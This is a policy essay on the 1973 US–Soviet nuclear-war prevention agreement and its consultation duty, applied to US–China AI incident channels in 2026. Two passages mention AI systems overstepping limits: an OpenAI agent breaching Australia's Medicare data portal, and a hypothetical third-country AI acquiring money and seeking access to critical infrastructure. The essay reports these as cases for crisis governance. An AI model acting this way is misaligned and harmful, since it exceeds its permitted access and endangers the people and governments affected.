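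Citing Article II rather than Article IV suited Washington. Article II supported its objection to Moscow's threat to send troops, although the Soviets could have answered that Egypt had invited them and that Article VI protects collective self-defense. Citing Article IV would have raised the question of why Washington had put its nuclear forces on alert about six hours before replying. Burr notes that when the Americans cited the Basic Principles, they similarly left out the clause against seeking unilateral advantage, which neither government was observing.

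One Soviet proposal for answering the alert also invoked the agreement, by requesting an explanation from Nixon "in accordance with Article IV" and announcing the request publicly to counter the White House's account of the crisis. This would have stretched the text, but refusing would have embarrassed Washington.

### How the crisis ended

Brezhnev chose to calm things down instead. In the letter Dobrynin delivered on the afternoon of 25 October, he ignored the accusation about Article II and did not ask for an explanation of the alert. He said he had sent seventy Soviet observers to Egypt and was ready to work with American ones. Kissinger was visibly pleased and admitted he had not been sure Brezhnev would react this way. That afternoon the Security Council set up a UN force to supervise the ceasefire, which removed the case for a joint superpower force.

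The Third Army was still trapped. On 26 October Brezhnev sent another hotline message asking Nixon to make Israel let supplies through. He also complained about the alert for the first time, writing that it had surprised him and would not intimidate the Soviet Union. Nixon answered in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* that Washington had taken Brezhnev's words about unilateral steps seriously. Kissinger meanwhile warned Dinitz that Washington would not permit Israel to destroy the army. By the morning of 27 October, Israel had accepted an Egyptian proposal for direct talks and a supply convoy.

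Washington had consulted its allies less than it had consulted Moscow, which received Nixon's letter before NATO learned that American forces were on alert. At NATO's council on 26 October, several allies complained that they had heard of the alert more than seven hours late. The American ambassador, Donald Rumsfeld, reported with some sympathy that they felt "irrelevant."

### Did either side break the agreement?

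It is easy to argue that both governments violated the agreement. Moscow gave no warning of the attack and threatened to send troops. Washington encouraged Israel to press on after the ceasefire, then raised the readiness of its nuclear forces without telling Moscow. Each act increased the risk of the confrontation that both governments had committed to avoid under Article I.

In the agreement's defense, the two governments kept talking throughout the war. They communicated by telephone, letter and hotline, and in person in Moscow. They wrote or supported three ceasefire resolutions, and American and Soviet forces never fought each other. Kissinger told his staff on 23 October that without the close relationship with Moscow the war "could have easily escalated." His remark is less reassuring because he made it a day before the alert, but Burr also concludes that détente prevented a serious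 clash. When Brezhnev threatened to act alone, the Americans could also point to the agreement he had signed.

The defense under Article IV is stronger than it first looks, because the article does not require notice before an alert, and an exchange of letters counts as consultation even when one letter contains a threat. The charges under Articles I and II are harder to answer. American conduct after 21 October looks particularly poor, because Kissinger had just negotiated the ceasefire that he then gave Israel leeway to violate. Moscow's worst failure was its silence before 6 October.

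On the night of 24 October, the two governments also disagreed about the facts, for reasons that had little to do with bad faith. Washington believed that the front was quiet, while Brezhnev believed that Israel was still attacking. Burr suggests that slow Soviet communications may explain part of the difference. A joint check on events at Suez might have done more good than another exchange of accusations, but the agreement provided no means of making one. Drawing on newly declassified evidence, Radchenko (2018) similarly argues in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* that what Americans had long seen as a Soviet attempt to undercut them was bad crisis management in Moscow.

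### Did the agreement make a difference?

The agreement is hard to credit with the outcome, because every channel the leaders used was older than it, and they would very probably have talked in October 1973 even without Article IV.

There is also no good evidence that Article II restrained Brezhnev. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat with inside knowledge of the crisis, recalled that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops, and that Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about unilateral steps to pressure Washington. If he was right, there was no planned intervention for the article or the alert to prevent. On 25 October, Kissinger told China's representative that the threat was a bluff, though he later said he had not seen it as one at the time.

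Better evidence would have to come from records of how the two governments made their decisions. Politburo minutes that showed someone arguing against a step because it would break the agreement would be strong evidence that the agreement had an influence. So would drafts of Brezhnev's invitation of 19 October that tied it to Article IV, or a record of the White House meeting that showed officials weighing a duty to consult before ordering the alert. A comparison with earlier crises would also help. If Moscow and Washington talked just as quickly and frankly in the crises of 1970, the agreement added little in 1973. The evidence so far supports a smaller effect. The agreement gave each side language for accusing the other, which the Americans used.

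### After 1973

There is no well-documented case of either government invoking Article IV in a later crisis. Moscow did try to give the agreement more weight by getting other states to endorse it. Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent Kissinger recommendations for resisting this effort, and the Office of the Historian has published them. The proposed American position was that the agreement was bilateral and that neither party should act on such endorsements without the other's full consent. This was a retreat from Kissinger's statement to reporters in June 1973 that the agreement's obligations were in effect multilateral.

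Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford briefly revived the idea of a stronger pact at Vladivostok in November 1974. They discussed a treaty on how to respond if a third country attacked the United States or the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon had raised the idea with Brezhnev earlier. The proposal resembled the Soviet offer that Washington had rejected in 1970, and no treaty followed.

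Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive." He had reason to play it down, given how the allies and China had received it, but the record of October 1973 mostly supports his judgment. Nixon had not expected much more. On the day of the signing, he told his press secretary, Ron Ziegler, that every war starts by breaking a treaty.

Interest in the agreement revived when relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. In March 2018 Adam Scheinman, a former US nonproliferation envoy, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that governments should borrow from it to prevent nuclear war. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wrote about it in *Arms Control Today* in November 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine and a month after President Joe Biden warned of the risk of "Armageddon."

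Reviving the agreement would take little work, because the text already exists. A public reaffirmation would also give other governments a standard to cite when a nuclear power makes threats. But the same text did not prevent the October 1973 alert, four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. A revived version would need to add at least prompt notice of nuclear alerts and a way for the parties to compare information about any ongoing fighting.

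## Applying the consultation duty to AI crises between the United States and China

Writers who look to the Cold War for ways to handle an AI crisis mostly pass over the 1973 agreement, and none seems to propose it by name as a model for AI. The Hoover Institution essay came close, but it drew on détente in general. The usual precedents are the 1963 hotline, the 1971 accidents agreement and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) based a proposal on the hotline and the accidents agreement, and noted that a US national commission on AI had suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on Incidents at Sea.

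This preference makes sense because those agreements give officials equipment to use or specific events to report. The 1973 agreement adds a general duty to consult, which the United States and China have not publicly accepted for AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) stress in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already thought the restraint was wise, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The statement contains no promise to talk in a crisis. An AI meeting in Geneva that May had gone badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy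 officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and political complaints.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI talks again. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

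The agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. The two governments published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents," using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council's version is almost the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI." The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The State Council did not use it, and neither did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

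The two terms probably reflect only Trump's taste in words. But they would give a reluctant government an excuse not to communicate, since an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a database has clearly caused an AI incident but only arguably a superintelligence incident. The change from Bessent's proposal matters more. Bessent had asked for a way to notify, but both published texts mention only a way to communicate, with no promise to use it.

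Two other results of the summit are relevant to crises. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control." Lonergan (2026) reads this as an echo of the 2024 statement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which of the two arrangements would cover a malfunctioning military drone.

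In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the direct channel the two governments were setting up would let either promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Russian state media report. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

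There is no public report that the November exchange had taken place by early December or that it settled anything, though the governments could have met without announcing it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as set for that month. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day, they and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

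### The proposals and their models

Ruhl wrote two years before the channel existed and proposed more than the governments have since announced. The proposed hotline would cover both civilian and military AI, either through a new line or through an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the lines Washington and Beijing already had, a leaders' hotline from 1998 and the military Defense Telephone Link from 2008. Ruhl also suggested an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", based on the 1971 accidents agreement, that might require each government to give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

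One of Ruhl's scenarios resembles the situations Article IV was written for. In it, China learns that an AI system built by a leading laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither Washington nor Beijing caused the problem, and they may have only minutes to deal with it together.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put less weight on the line and more on the people who would use it. They want a standing dialogue modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), a 1998 arrangement under which US and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The dialogue would have four jobs:

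- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- share information routinely;
- set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consult after an incident and review it.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in them. The MMCA's history only partly supports this. The agreement was three years old when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and China suspended MMCA meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

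MacCarthy and Schonander ask for much less. They want a regular exchange between technical experts on testing and reducing a few specific risks, with no bargaining and no shared rules. They reject the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the talks could become a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, because they think the next phase cannot achieve that much. Yet they briefly mention that the exchange might include a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens, which is a limited form of consultation duty.

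Lonergan classes the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The agreement does not slow AI development or change the balance of AI power, and it includes no enforcement or verification. On that reading, the 1973 agreement is a slightly odd precedent because it was formally binding, though just as unenforceable.

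Chinese researchers have made compatible suggestions. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, recommends starting with misuse by nonstate actors and proposes confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

The best evidence on which topics official talks could make progress on is a small poll by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in September 2026. Seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from the AI safety field and unofficial "Track II" dialogues, rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5. They scored each one for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

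Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics with the highest combined scores were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from nonstate actors, and nuclear risk. The exact rankings don't mean much, because there were only thirteen respondents, found through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals. The gap between the groups is more informative, because the more pessimistic group was the one that had dealt directly with Chinese officials.

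### How the channel compares with Article IV

| | 1973 agreement | AI incident channel, as made public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk of nuclear conflict appears | An "AI" or "SI" incident; "serious," in Bessent's account; no definition |
| Who must notice it | Either government | Not stated |
| Speed | "Immediately" | "Promptly," in Bessent's account; nothing in the published texts |
| Channel | None named | A dedicated one; staffing unknown |
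| Information owed | None specified | None specified |
| Third parties | Covers some dangers that start elsewhere; each side may inform others | Not mentioned |
| Exemptions | Self-defense, the UN Charter, existing commitments | None published |

As of 2026, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for talks but have published no duty to use it, whereas the 1973 agreement committed the United States and the Soviet Union to consult without naming a channel. A channel may be more useful than a duty on an ordinary day, because officials can test it and learn who answers. In a crisis, however, either government could stay silent without breaking a published commitment.

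Bessent's version also concerns warning rather than consultation, and a warning can be a single one-way message. The difference would matter if the two governments disagreed about what had happened, as Washington and Moscow did on the night of 24 October 1973. A Chinese official who receives a warning about a runaway American system will want to know whether it is still running and how Washington knows. Godek and Elmgren provide for consultation, but only after an incident.

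The channel may also be narrower than Article IV because, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. That would leave out Ruhl's third-country laboratory. It might also leave out a criminal group running a modified Chinese open-source model from elsewhere, although nonstate misuse is the danger the two governments agree on most.

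Finally, the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, and Bessent, a finance official, has been its main American spokesman. At the September summit the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, which will be hard if the same officials handle both. Article IV was separate from any trade deal, although either government could still link the two in practice.

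### What a duty on governments would have changed in the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

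A US–China duty to consult would not have helped Australia. At most, a clause like Article V would have left Washington free to tell the Australians what it knew. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the portal had been Chinese and Washington and Beijing had been required to consult as soon as either saw what appeared to be a serious AI incident.

The duty's effect depends largely on whether Beijing noticed the intrusion. If it did not, the duty would probably have changed nothing for three months. OpenAI is not a government and would not have had to warn Beijing, and Washington could not have reported an intrusion it did not know about. Once OpenAI told Washington, officials would still have had to decide whether a breach with minor effects was serious enough to mention.

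If Beijing did notice the intrusion, the duty would have been more useful. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers without being able to tell whether an AI agent had acted on its own or American intelligence was responsible. Under a rule like Article IV, their suspicion alone would have been grounds to demand talks, and Washington would have had a reason to question American AI companies in June. But American officials who knew nothing might have denied everything in good faith. When the truth came out in September, Beijing would have had good reason to think they had lied, and the next warning through the channel would have been harder to believe.

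The missing piece is a rule that makes companies report such incidents to their own government quickly. In 2024, Ruhl could cite a Biden executive order that required companies to tell the government about major training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a newer order that sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on model risks, but this falls well short of a duty to report a breach within days. The industry representatives Godek and Elmgren propose would help officials understand an incident, and Kimmel would also involve laboratories in preparing talks. Neither step would make a company disclose a breach it preferred to keep quiet.

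### Other objections

The most common doubt is whether China would answer. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks calls on an AI hotline could also go unanswered. Ruhl accepts that China has a history of ignoring such calls but sees this as a reason to practice using hotlines. In 2020, however, when the Chinese military feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart.

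The 2020 call offered reassurance to a worried government, while the 2023 call would have pressed an embarrassed one for an explanation. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments should find it easier to answer calls on a channel where each reports problems with its own models than on one used for accusations. Getting the embarrassed government to place the call is harder than getting the other government to answer.

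Defining an AI incident is difficult for political as well as technical reasons. Kimmel warns that Beijing may use words such as "secure and controllable" to mean protection from foreign threats, and Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party. Beijing could therefore regard hostile political material from an American model as an incident, which Washington would not accept. Article IV does not define the danger that requires consultation, but neither government needed a definition to recognize it in October 1973.

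One answer is to begin with a short list, for which MacCarthy and Schonander suggest cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Their list overlaps with the Tsinghua proposal, so a common list looks achievable. The Medicare breach would fit awkwardly on it, because nobody has suggested that a terrorist or criminal was behind the breach, and the harm was small.

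A useful warning may also give away secrets. If Washington explains how an American agent got into a network, it also tells Beijing what the model can do and perhaps how to repeat the attack. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, observes in *MAD problem* that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to separate from information important to AI development. For testing, the same article describes a way around this, in which both countries adopt common measures of dangerous behavior but keep their results private. Something similar could work for a first warning, which might name the affected systems but leave out the method. It would work less well in later consultations, because the other government would need some evidence that the problem was under control.

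American critics disagree about whether the talks will achieve too much or too little. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns of a drift toward enforceable limits on American companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The agreement so far gives little reason for this concern, since it places no limits on anyone's AI.

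The opposite worry is better supported. Kimmel reports the argument that both governments may want to talk without acting, whether to look responsible or to fill out a summit document. The example given is Xi's 2015 promise not to support commercial cyber theft. The promise did not last, and neither side could enforce it, partly because a breach depended on the other government's intent. A promise to give warning within a fixed time would be easier to judge, because the other government could at least check when the warning arrived.
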